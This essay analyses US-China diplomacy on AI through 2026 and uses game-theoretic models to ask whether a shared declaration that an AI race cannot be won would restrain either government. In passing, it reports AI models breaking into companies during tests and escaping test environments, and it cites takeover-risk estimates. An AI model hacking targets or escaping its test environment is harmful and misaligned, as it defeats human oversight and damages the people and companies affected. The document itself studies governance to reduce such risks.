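American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each side published its own account, and there was no joint statement or common project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this agreement in their accounts of the meeting.

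The Lima sentence has become the main precedent for American and Chinese agreement on AI. Like the Reagan–Gorbachev formula, it is short and concerns nuclear war, but it contains only a rule, with no belief about what would happen if anyone broke it. Neither government had to change a plan to agree to it, because neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch its missiles.

Official talks then lapsed under the new American administration, though unofficial ones continued. In October 2025 American and Chinese experts on the digital economy agreed on a text that cites both America's action plan and China's AI Plus (NCUSCR, 2026). In it they state that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone". The experts did not speak for their governments, but they advise officials on both sides and evidently agreed that the danger is shared.

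Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. He said that the two countries, as "two leading AI powers", needed to work together to develop and govern the technology (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US government had issued no similar statement when CSIS, a Washington think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. CSIS found the discussion of AI and chips surprisingly muted. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful, concluding that the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework.

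Trade negotiators took up the subject on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The presidents accepted the idea, and each government published its version of the result on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions together, and they match almost word for word. Both announce a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. One difference is that the White House expected the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government expected it "in" November.

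The one large difference is the name of the technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says that both leaders agreed to use the term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "AI Dialogue", refers to "AI incidents", and does not use "super intelligence". It lists the dialogue seventh, between police cooperation on drugs and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. Xi may have agreed to the term as a courtesy in conversation, or the White House may have overstated what he agreed to.

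Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that do not exist yet, while Trump's "super intelligence" includes today's chatbots. Both governments would find it easier to accept a declaration that nobody can win a race to superintelligence than one about AI in general, because the narrower declaration would leave ordinary competition alone. But the American government's broader use of the word has made it ambiguous, and if the two delegations read it differently, the declaration could commit one to far more than the other.

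By mid-November the channel was still mostly an idea. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on the 17th, notes that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments had also not defined an incident, so each can decide for itself whether an event is serious enough to report. If a Chinese model broke into an American company during a test, as American models have broken into several companies, Beijing might consider it an embarrassing mistake, while Washington would want to know at once that it was not an attack.

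After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". If so, they had gone well beyond Lima, since most military decisions don't involve nuclear weapons. Elsewhere in the interview he used narrower wording, saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but might be allowed under the others. Public knowledge of the understanding comes from Bessent, and only a published text could settle which version Xi accepted.

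### What no joint text contains

Little of this record consists of words that both governments signed.

| Occasion | Point of agreement | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Each government separately |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | China first, alone |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Each government separately, in nearly the same words |
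| Washington, September 2026 | AI is to be called "super intelligence" | The United States |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions | The United States |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (with Russia) | Nothing on AI | All three, in one text |

The leaders did issue a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin at Shenzhen, which reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won, but none of its four points mentioned AI. The subject was on their minds, since Trump told the APEC leaders that day that AI's bad elements needed careful management, and Bessent's understanding on military decisions dates from the same visit. Russia's presence may explain the omission, because the AI talks are between Washington and Beijing. The American and Chinese leaders could still have added a sentence on AI to a bilateral statement, but they did not.

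None of these texts describes AI as a race or contains the claim that nobody can win one. The nearest thing in any document that both governments have signed is in the older Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit in Britain in November 2023, which the United States and China joined along with 26 other countries and the European Union. It acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Reagan and Gorbachev also wrote of "catastrophic consequences" in 1985, but those would come from fighting, whereas the Bletchley harms could come from a model whose maker had no rival. The declaration's signers promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but did not promise to slow down or stop trying to lead.

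The Biden administration signed that text, but the Trump administration has moved away from such documents. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused.

The Geneva statement's pledge not to seek military superiority, its only rule for peacetime, also has a weak counterpart. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters after the September summit that the presidents had agreed to base their relationship on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Fairness, he said, meant rejecting a zero-sum game and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). The word "fairness" comes from the Chinese list of agreed points, but the explanation is Wang's own, and he was talking about the relationship in general. An American official who accepted it would have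 trouble defending the chip controls, whose purpose is to keep an advantage.

### Why each side distrusts the other's caution

Bessent thinks American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that criminals and spies use in cyberattacks. He may well be right about the attacks, but to a Chinese official this is a safety argument for keeping China behind. Bessent made it in the same week as the new limits on rented chips.

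Chinese suspicion of this kind goes back to the first talks. Six days before the Geneva meeting in May 2024, members of Congress from both parties unveiled a bill to help the government restrict exports of AI systems. A Chinese expert named Zhu told China Daily that American "suppression and containment" made the dialogue harder. Another commentator in the paper said Beijing wanted the United Nations to lead on AI rules so that the rules would not become a means to "suppress, frustrate and encircle other nations".

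American officials see that preference for the United Nations as another trap. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded to the September agreement by insisting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control". Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. American companies have the most advanced models, so rules on those models would affect them first. Americans who doubt that Beijing would enforce such rules at home have a further reason to see Xi's calls for human control as an easy way to slow the United States.

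Each suspicion has some logic, because the common proposals would affect the two countries differently. A freeze would preserve the American lead, while a slowdown by the leader alone would help China. American critics said Amodei's plan to pace the frontier would help China in this way. Amodei also supports chip controls, so a Chinese reader could conclude that he wants a slower race with China further behind.

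Trump's explanation of his reluctance in September makes the distrust worse. He believes that guardrails slow AI development. Anyone who believes that will hear a rival's proposal for more guardrails as a request to slow down, whatever the rival's motive. The same proposal would sound harmless to someone who believed that careful developers make better products, but Trump's statements on AI contain little support for that belief.

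*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two governments to exchange technical methods without negotiating an arms-control deal. The talks would cover cyber threats, the misuse of AI to make weapons and failures of reliability, and would leave out disputes over export controls, open models and Chinese access to American models. The paper also recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, since a poor match was one reason the 2024 meeting stalled. This is sensible advice for getting a meeting to happen, but it removes from the agenda everything that affects who is ahead. Such talks could succeed for years without either government learning whether the other thinks the race can be won.

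A government that expected to win the race would want the incident channel as much as one that expected everybody to lose. A warning that a model has escaped its test environment doesn't slow down either country, and it may keep the country that receives it from mistaking a malfunction for an attack.

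## Whether agreeing that nobody wins would stop anyone racing

Suppose that the American and Chinese governments sincerely agreed that an AI race would end badly for both. Each would still have to decide whether to race, and its best choice could depend on what it expected the other to do. Game theorists analyse such decisions by listing what each side gains or loses from every combination of choices. The shared belief could stop a race in only one of their two best-known games.

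### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) retells the usual story, in which police question two suspects separately and each can keep silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so agreeing beforehand to keep silent would not help.

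In an assurance game, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help and the rabbit if not. A promise can help because neither hunter gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. Writers on AI also call this game a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

Building nuclear weapons is a prisoner's dilemma and using them is an assurance game, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose an arsenal costs 1 and lets its owner take 2 from an unarmed rival. A state that builds alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2, while if both build, each loses 1. Once both are armed, neither wants to attack a rival that can retaliate, but a government certain that an attack was coming might strike first to destroy some of the enemy's missiles. The Reagan–Gorbachev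 formula was about using the weapons, and both countries went on building them, whereas a declaration about an AI race would be about building AI.

### A worked example

Two states each choose to race or to hold. If both hold, each gets 0. If one wins, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. In a catastrophe, each gets −400. A state that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability q and otherwise wins. If both race, they cause a catastrophe with probability r and otherwise are equally likely to win. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

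A lone racer's expected payoff is 100(1 − q) − 400q = 100 − 500q. The expected payoff for a state that holds while its rival races is −100(1 − q) − 400q = −100 − 300q. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is as likely to gain 100 as to lose 100, so each state's expected payoff from both racing is −400r.

| | Low risk (q = 10%, r = 15%) | High risk (q = 25%, r = 35%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 each | 0 each |
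| One races alone | 50 for the racer, −130 for the other | −25 for the racer, −175 for the other |
| Both race | −60 each | −140 each |

When the risk is low, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds, the government gains 50 by racing and 0 by holding. If the rival races, the government loses 60 by racing and 130 by holding. Both governments therefore race and lose 60 each, when they could have had 0 by both holding. They could sincerely sign a declaration that nobody wins, since both expect to lose, but neither would have a reason to stop racing.

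When the risk is high, a government that races alone loses 25, so it does best to hold if it is sure its rival will. If the rival races, the government loses 175 by holding and 140 by racing. Holding therefore saves 25 if the rival holds and loses an extra 35 if the rival races. If p is the probability that the rival holds, holding is better when 25p is greater than 35(1 − p), so p must be above 35/60, or about 58 per cent. This is an assurance game, and a declaration could matter if it raised each side's confidence that the other will hold from, say, 50 per cent to 65.

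One game changes into the other when racing alone stops being worthwhile. This happens when 100 − 500q falls below zero, so q must exceed 100/500, or 20 per cent. The 100 is the value of winning, and the 500 is that value plus the loss from catastrophe. The LessWrong post derives the same rule. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, racing alone is not worthwhile at any risk above 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

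Two leaders who agree about the odds can therefore disagree about whether to race. According to the same post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. In the worked example, a 10 per cent risk leaves a government in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would not if the government thought catastrophe ten times as bad as victory was good. One reader of the post objected that victory might be as good as catastrophe would be bad, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. The reader added that a powerful person might race hoping that superintelligence would spare them ageing and death. A leader with that hope could value victory far more than the country does.

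Politicians talk most about the loss from being beaten, but it doesn't affect the threshold because it matters only when the rival races. If that loss were 200 in the high-risk case, a government would have to be about 76 per cent sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 58 per cent, before it held back itself. So fear of defeat makes a declaration harder to rely on but cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

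### Why a worse disaster might restrain nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, reaches a bleaker result. Tan starts with the race already under way and asks when a state would deploy AGI to stop its rival from deploying first. The state that deploys pays an investment I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the state gains a prize V, less any share S that goes to the rival. Otherwise both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. The two states can expect:

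- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead when the leader's total is larger. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both totals and cancels out, so a state will deploy once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's total is above zero, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", a government expects to lose by deploying but to lose more by waiting.

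Suppose the investment is 10, the AGI is 75 per cent likely to be safe, a disaster means a loss of 400 and the follower gets no share of the prize. A state would deploy to avoid coming second once the prize was worth about 13, although deploying loses on average until the prize is worth about 147. With a prize of 100, deploying loses 35 on average, and waiting while the rival deploys loses 100. If the loss from a disaster were 800, deploying would lose on average until the prize reached 280, but the state would still deploy at 13. A worse disaster therefore makes deploying more foolish but no less likely. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a short version for policymakers, Tan notes that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding.

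The same thing happens in the worked example when the rival races. If D is the loss from a catastrophe, a state that joins the race instead of holding gains 100(1 − q) − (r − q)D. If a second racer adds no risk, r equals q and the D term is zero. With q at 25 per cent, joining is then better by 75 whether D is 400 or 400 million.

But D still matters if the rival holds, because a state that also holds avoids the disaster altogether. If q and r are both 25 per cent and D is 400, a government needs to be 75 per cent sure that its rival will hold to choose to hold itself. If D is 1,000, it needs to be only 30 per cent sure. The belief that AI could be disastrous therefore still helps to prevent a race, though it may not stop one that both sides regard as certain.

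Tan knows that the result depends on this. Abraham and colleagues had found that cooperation can be stable when the shared harm from reckless development exceeds what a country expects to gain by being reckless alone. Tan replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas by now the opponent's acceleration is "the default". That claim about China and the United States is doubtful. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that so far only Washington seemed to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If Beijing is mostly trying to spread ordinary AI through its economy, American officials who treat a Chinese sprint as inevitable could be creating the situation that Tan describes.

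### How a nuclear standoff differs

Tan compares this race with mutual assured destruction. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not attack survives and keeps what it has, so waiting is worth about 0 and brings no disaster to offset the risk of attacking. The prize that would justify a first strike is (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. With the same numbers as before, the threshold is about 147 when the loss from disaster, D, is 400, and 280 when it is 800. The more destruction both sides expect, the harder a first strike is to justify, whereas in Tan's AI race the threshold stays at 13.

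In this comparison, a nuclear state that waits expects its rival to wait too, while an AI state that waits expects its rival to deploy. But a nuclear government convinced that missiles were about to be launched at it could not save itself by waiting either, which is why the war scare of 1983 was dangerous.

The main difference is in what deters a rival, since a nuclear attacker should expect ruin, while an AI developer may hope to escape an accident. The worked example can represent a nuclear standoff if q and r are both set at 90 per cent. Attacking alone then brings a loss of 350. If the enemy attacks, the loss is 360 for attacking and 370 for holding back. A government would therefore attack only if it were more than 97 per cent sure that the enemy was going to. Reagan and Gorbachev needed very little trust for their sentence to be a sensible guide, while governments in the high-risk AI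 case would need to be 58 per cent sure that their rival would hold back.

### If the loser keeps its nuclear weapons

Tan also assumes that the follower has no second strike and that victory is total, because AGI would let its owner dominate the rival in every field. These are one assumption, since a country that can still destroy its rival's cities has not lost everything.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that AGI would disarm a nuclear power. Submarines are small and hard to find in a vast ocean, where physics limits how far engine noise carries through churning water. Nuclear weapons use old technology and aren't connected to any network a hacker could reach. A threatened government could also give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically. These measures would make a disarming strike harder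 but an accidental war more likely. If deterrence held, Goldstein and Salib think the United States could lose the AI race and still defend its own territory. It could no longer police the rest of the world, since nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over the South China Sea. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy likewise argues that AI will not necessarily let one nuclear power dominate another while deterrence lasts.

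Others expect deterrence to weaken. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today because an attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not fast and precise enough to destroy them. AI could improve both the search and the missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons might knock out command systems, and that every nuclear power would have to plan for this possibility as it became more feasible. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position. It argues that a country with a large technological lead could probably carry out a disarming strike but could not be certain enough of success to justify trying. This view seems the most plausible, because one missed submarine could destroy several of the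 attacker's cities.

If the loser keeps its deterrent, winning is worth less and losing does less harm. Suppose that in the low-risk case a winner gains 30 instead of 100, and a loser loses 30 instead of 100. Racing alone then loses 13 instead of gaining 50, even though the odds of catastrophe are the same. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which a government needs to be only 35 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. A declaration could therefore work by convincing governments that victory would be limited, even if they still disagreed about how hard superintelligence is to control.

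Limited victory helps much less once the rival is certain to race. Tan proposes a treaty guaranteeing the runner-up a share of the prize, and calculates the share needed to eliminate the suicide region. With an investment of 10, a 75 per cent chance of safety and a loss of 400 from disaster, the runner-up would need about 48 per cent. A surviving nuclear arsenal would protect a country's territory, but seems unlikely to secure it nearly half the benefits of superintelligence.

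Tan's follower can only deploy or wait, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a real government could attack the leader's project, even at the risk of nuclear war. In the worked example, q should include the risk of war as well as loss of control. A 10 per cent chance of an accident and a separate 15 per cent chance of war would together move a government from the low-risk case to the high-risk one. Tan's assumption of total victory also undermines the idea that only an accident could stop the winner, because a more total victory gives the loser more reason to use force.

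### Which beliefs a declaration would have to change

In the worked example, two states that race each lose 60 when the risk is low and 140 when it is high, so nobody wins in either case. Believing that a joint race is ruinous would not stop them racing in the low-risk case. For that, a government would have to believe that it would lose even if it raced alone, as a nuclear attacker would lose by attacking. It could sign a declaration that nobody can win an AI race and still think that it would win easily if its rival stopped.

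Each government would also have to believe that its rival was likely enough to hold, and how likely depends on what it would lose by guessing wrong in either direction. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their assurance game with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 1 for a joint race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding alone. With those numbers, a government should hold if it thinks the chance of its rival holding is above 11 per cent, so they conclude that inspections could be far from perfect. They say the required probability falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens, but that is not always so. If a rival's racing lowered a government's payoff by 100 whether or not it raced too, the gap would widen, but the government would need exactly as much confidence as before. This is Tan's cancellation again. Making both governments more afraid of a joint race does little unless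 they also become more afraid of racing alone, or of making a rival's race worse by joining it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how strong such beliefs would have to be. They assume, based on surveys of AI researchers, that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and they compare how bad a catastrophe would be with how good a safe victory would be. They consider two states that are level in a winner-takes-all race and fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. By their formulas, a state pauses if its rival does once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, but pauses even if its rival races only when catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, its choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to pause. Even when the rival races, the harm of catastrophe does not cancel out completely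 from the comparison between racing and pausing, because a state that pauses can still finish first, and a careful winner prevents the disaster.

When one state is ahead, the two need different amounts of convincing. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. By the same formulas, it would not race, even against a racing rival, once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The state behind would race against a leader that has stopped until catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". A declaration between unequal rivals would therefore have to change the follower's beliefs more than the leader's. Roussel and colleagues think governments' fear of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not that any government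 considers catastrophe several times as bad as victory is good.

Tan shows that a state which thinks its AGI is safer than its rival's also has an extra reason to deploy first, equal to the difference in safety multiplied by the harm a disaster would do. If a government thinks its AGI is 75 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 65 per cent, this "saviour premium" is 40 when the harm is 400 and 80 when it is 800. A declaration that convinced both governments the danger was greater than they had thought could therefore make each more anxious to deploy first. American officials who say that the United States must lead because Chinese AI is dangerous already reason this way. To restrain them, a declaration would have to persuade them that a second racer adds to the danger even when that racer is the United States.

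Whether countries race also depends on how soon they expect AGI. Abraham and colleagues consider a version in which the two countries choose again in every round and AGI might arrive in any of them. If AGI probably will not arrive soon, each country can answer a rival's sprint with its own, and the steady returns from careful development have time to add up. A government that expects AGI within a year has little to lose from later punishment. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that counting the risks that build up on the way to AGI could also make cooperation possible.

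An older model gives more hope that fear of disaster can help even after a race has begun. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that cannot drop out but can choose how careful to be. Each team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. "Enmity" measures how bad it is for a team to see another succeed, compared with a disaster. In the worked example, being beaten is 200 units worse than winning and a catastrophe is 500 units worse, so enmity is 0.4.

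Suppose that dropping all precautions helps a team twice as much as the largest possible advantage in skill, and that nobody knows how skilled any team is. With enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 37.5 per cent with two teams and 75 per cent with five. If the loss from catastrophe were 900 instead of 400, enmity would fall to 0.2 and two teams would take every precaution. A worse disaster cannot have this effect in Tan's model because the risk is the same whoever deploys, whereas in the older model a team that cuts corners makes its own victory more dangerous. Hurrying probably does add to the risk, so the older model is more realistic on this point. It suggests that a declaration which left both governments racing might still make them more careful.

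Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With the same two teams and enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster rises from 37.5 per cent to 59 per cent when each team knows both teams' skill, and to 76 per cent when each knows only its own. A team that learns it is close behind has a reason to cut corners, which gives the leader a reason to do the same. Tan expects something similar near the end of a race, when a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. In an assurance game, proof that a rival has stopped would reassure a government. But if both governments kept racing after signing, a dialogue that showed each how close the other was could make them less careful.

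## What would make a declaration about AI credible

In the high-risk example, a government should hold back only if it is at least about 58 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. A joint declaration can raise that confidence only if a government that secretly meant to race would have been less willing to sign it than one that meant to hold back.

### Why a rival might ignore the words

The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that promises help even in an assurance game, where nobody gains by breaking a promise that the other side keeps. A player who plans to defect may still be better off if the other player cooperates, and so will promise to cooperate. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

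The worked example meets Aumann's condition. A government that distrusts its rival and has decided to race loses 140 if the rival races too but only 25 if the rival holds back, so it gains 115 by convincing the rival that nobody can win. A sincere government also wants its rival to hold back and would use the same words. In the nuclear version, a government planning an attack loses 360 if its enemy attacks too and 350 if the enemy trusts it, so it gains only 10 by lying. A leader therefore has a strong motive to call an AI race unwinnable whatever he believes, but little reason to lie about a nuclear war.

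Real people are more trusting than Aumann's players. In their survey *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) accepted his logic but suspected that people would cooperate anyway. Charness (2000) tested this in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, using a version of the game that let one player send the other a message. Players cooperated 94 per cent of the time after a promise to cooperate, compared with 35 per cent when nobody could send messages. But promises had much less effect when the other player knew that the sender had already chosen a move. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) also found that messages helped, but that agreements were fragile when each player cared which move the other made, as Aumann had argued.

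These games were played for small stakes and don't prove anything about China or the United States, but Charness's result about timing still matters. A government that signs after approving a crash programme has already chosen its move, and its rival will see the signature as an attempt to slow the rival down. A declaration would therefore do more good before either government has such a programme.

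### Costs that a bluffer would not pay

A costly signal avoids Aumann's objection because its cost would deter a government that did not mean it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders create such costs. They tie their hands when they commit themselves so publicly that people at home will punish them for breaking the commitment. They sink costs when they spend something beforehand that they cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops.

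A president who says publicly that nobody can win an AI race commits himself only if somebody will punish him for racing afterwards. In Washington, much of the pressure would be to keep racing. Trump has promised Americans that they will win, and members of Congress who want a "decisive lead" would attack him for slowing down. Xi Jinping faces no competitive election, so foreigners have less reason to think that breaking his word would hurt him. He could still commit himself to some extent by writing the declaration into Party documents that officials have to follow. A treaty, or membership in a body with inspectors, would bind either leader more firmly. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that joining an institution can be both a commitment and a costly signal.

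The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a trustworthy government can win over a suspicious one by taking a risk that an untrustworthy government would refuse. This works if trustworthy governments will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Kydd applied the idea to Gorbachev, whose unequal cuts under the INF treaty fit it well. The experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly support the direction of the effects Kydd predicted.

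The worked example shows how large the risk has to be. Take one government that thinks the danger is low and will race whatever happens, and another that thinks the danger is high and would hold back if its rival did. The racer gets 50 if its rival holds back and loses 60 if its rival races, so the rival's trust is worth 110 to it. The sincere government gets 0 if both hold back and loses 140 if both race, so trust is worth 140 to it. Suppose a single gesture could win that trust. If the gesture lowered a government's payoff by 50, both governments would make it and the rival would learn nothing. If it lowered the payoff by 120, only the sincere government would make it.

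The gap between 110 and 140 is narrow, so governments should look for steps that would hurt a government that is racing more than others. Letting foreign inspectors into data centres is one, because it would make a racing government lose the race, whereas others would lose only some commercial secrets. Cancelling a large government project is another, provided the government does not quietly fund a company to do the same work.

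Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to make AI safe, noting that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing such research is worth doing, but it is a weaker signal of sincerity than it looks. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so even a government racing as hard as it could would share the same research. Sharing methods that also helped the rival build better models would be a stronger signal, but it would speed up the race.

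In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Installment costs are incurred over time, as when a state keeps troops abroad year after year. Reducible costs are incurred at the start, but the signaller recovers part of them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, every kind of cost made a signal more credible when it was high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. Monitoring equipment for data centres could serve as a reducible cost. A government that installed it would waste the money if it meant to cheat, but would recover most of the value if the agreement held.

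A declaration alone might be costly to make if investors believed it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models two leaders whose promises to cooperate lead companies to make expensive changes in anticipation of that cooperation. In the model, if competition is strong enough, a leader who means well can show it just by saying so. If Trump and Xi declared that a race to superintelligence was unwinnable, investors who believed them would sell shares in AI companies and stop paying for some data centres. A president who wanted to win would therefore avoid saying it. If share prices hardly moved on the day of the declaration, that would suggest investors did not believe it.

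### What the declaration could say

People outside government have already come close to declaring an AI race unwinnable. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. China analyst Paul Triolo's Cairo Review essay, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, is subtitled "No Winners, Many Losers in U.S.-China AI Race". RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) urged Trump to offer China a deal under which nobody builds superintelligence. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece published before the September summit, asked Trump and Xi for a treaty to end "reckless competition".

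The fullest text is the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), also known as the Rome Declaration, which came out of a meeting at the Vatican in July 2026. The laureates write that "we must disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear". They ask governments not to allow fully automated self-improvement in AI without the means to monitor and halt it. They also want a coordinated slowdown that outsiders can verify. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted any of these proposals.

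Some possible wordings are below, the laureates' rule among them in shortened form.

| Wording | What it commits the signers to | How a signer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI race cannot be won | Nothing, since it only states a belief | Say that competition over AI never ends, and carry on |
| A race to superintelligence cannot be won | Nothing, though a later crash programme would look foolish | Deny that the system it is building is superintelligence |
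| A race to superintelligence cannot be won and must never be run | Not racing | Say that it is going only as fast as safety allows |
| Neither side will seek a decisive advantage through AI | Limiting its aims in peacetime | Build a large lead and call it defensive |
| No self-improving AI without the means to monitor and halt it | A rule for laboratories | Keep one person nominally in charge, or exaggerate its ability to stop the system |
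| Each side will give notice of training runs above an agreed size | An act that others can partly check | Split one large run into several small ones |

The broadest declaration is the easiest to sign but the least credible, because a leader could sign a statement about "an AI race" while thinking of search engines rather than weapons. According to the review in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most scholars reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has so many uses besides weapons.

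Limiting the sentence to superintelligence fixes this only if both sides mean the same thing by the word. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence at Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they were both very interested but had not gone into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump uses the term to include today's products. A declaration would need to define the term, perhaps by what a system can do, such as carry out AI research without people.

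A declaration that an AI race cannot be won also has to mean that a country racing alone cannot win. Otherwise, a government that expected to win once its rival stopped could sign in good faith and keep racing.

The rule that an AI race "must never be run" depends on what counts as running one. Racing means giving up caution for speed, which no government will admit to doing. The pledge not to seek a decisive advantage is the closest counterpart to the 1985 pledge not to seek military superiority, and it is just as undefined. But it would be more informative than a statement that nobody can win, because a government that meant to dominate its rival would find it more awkward to sign.

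A declaration that took account of these problems might read: "Nobody knows how to win a race to superintelligence safely, even by running it alone, and we will not run one. We will not seek a decisive advantage over each other through AI. Our officials will meet within six months to agree how each of us can check this." The opening claims only what a government could honestly defend today, but it is clumsier than Reagan's sentence and would stop being true if somebody found a safe way to win. A blunter "cannot be won" would be easier to remember and to quote against a leader who broke the declaration, but nobody has shown that it is true.

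### What a rival would check

Chinese readers would probably start with American strategy documents. Trump's main plan for AI still has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In an essay from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the writer complains that the language of winning dominates American policy discussions and that Washington frames export controls and technology alliances as matters of national security. Replacing the title would require no sacrifice by itself, but it would constrain the president a little, because officials, companies and members of Congress could cite the new document against the next request for a crash programme. American readers would look for the same change in Beijing, where the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is still in force.

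A declaration's credibility would also depend on each signatory's domestic rules. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, interviewed in News Times' *Will Trump and Xi Try to Slow the AI Arms Race* (2026), said that many Chinese security scholars cited Trump's loosening of American restrictions on AI as proof that safety talks were a trap, though Jiang wanted the talks to continue. A president who signed a declaration but kept removing rules would confirm the sceptics' suspicion. Imposing limits on American laboratories after signing would do the president political damage at home that the sceptics could see.

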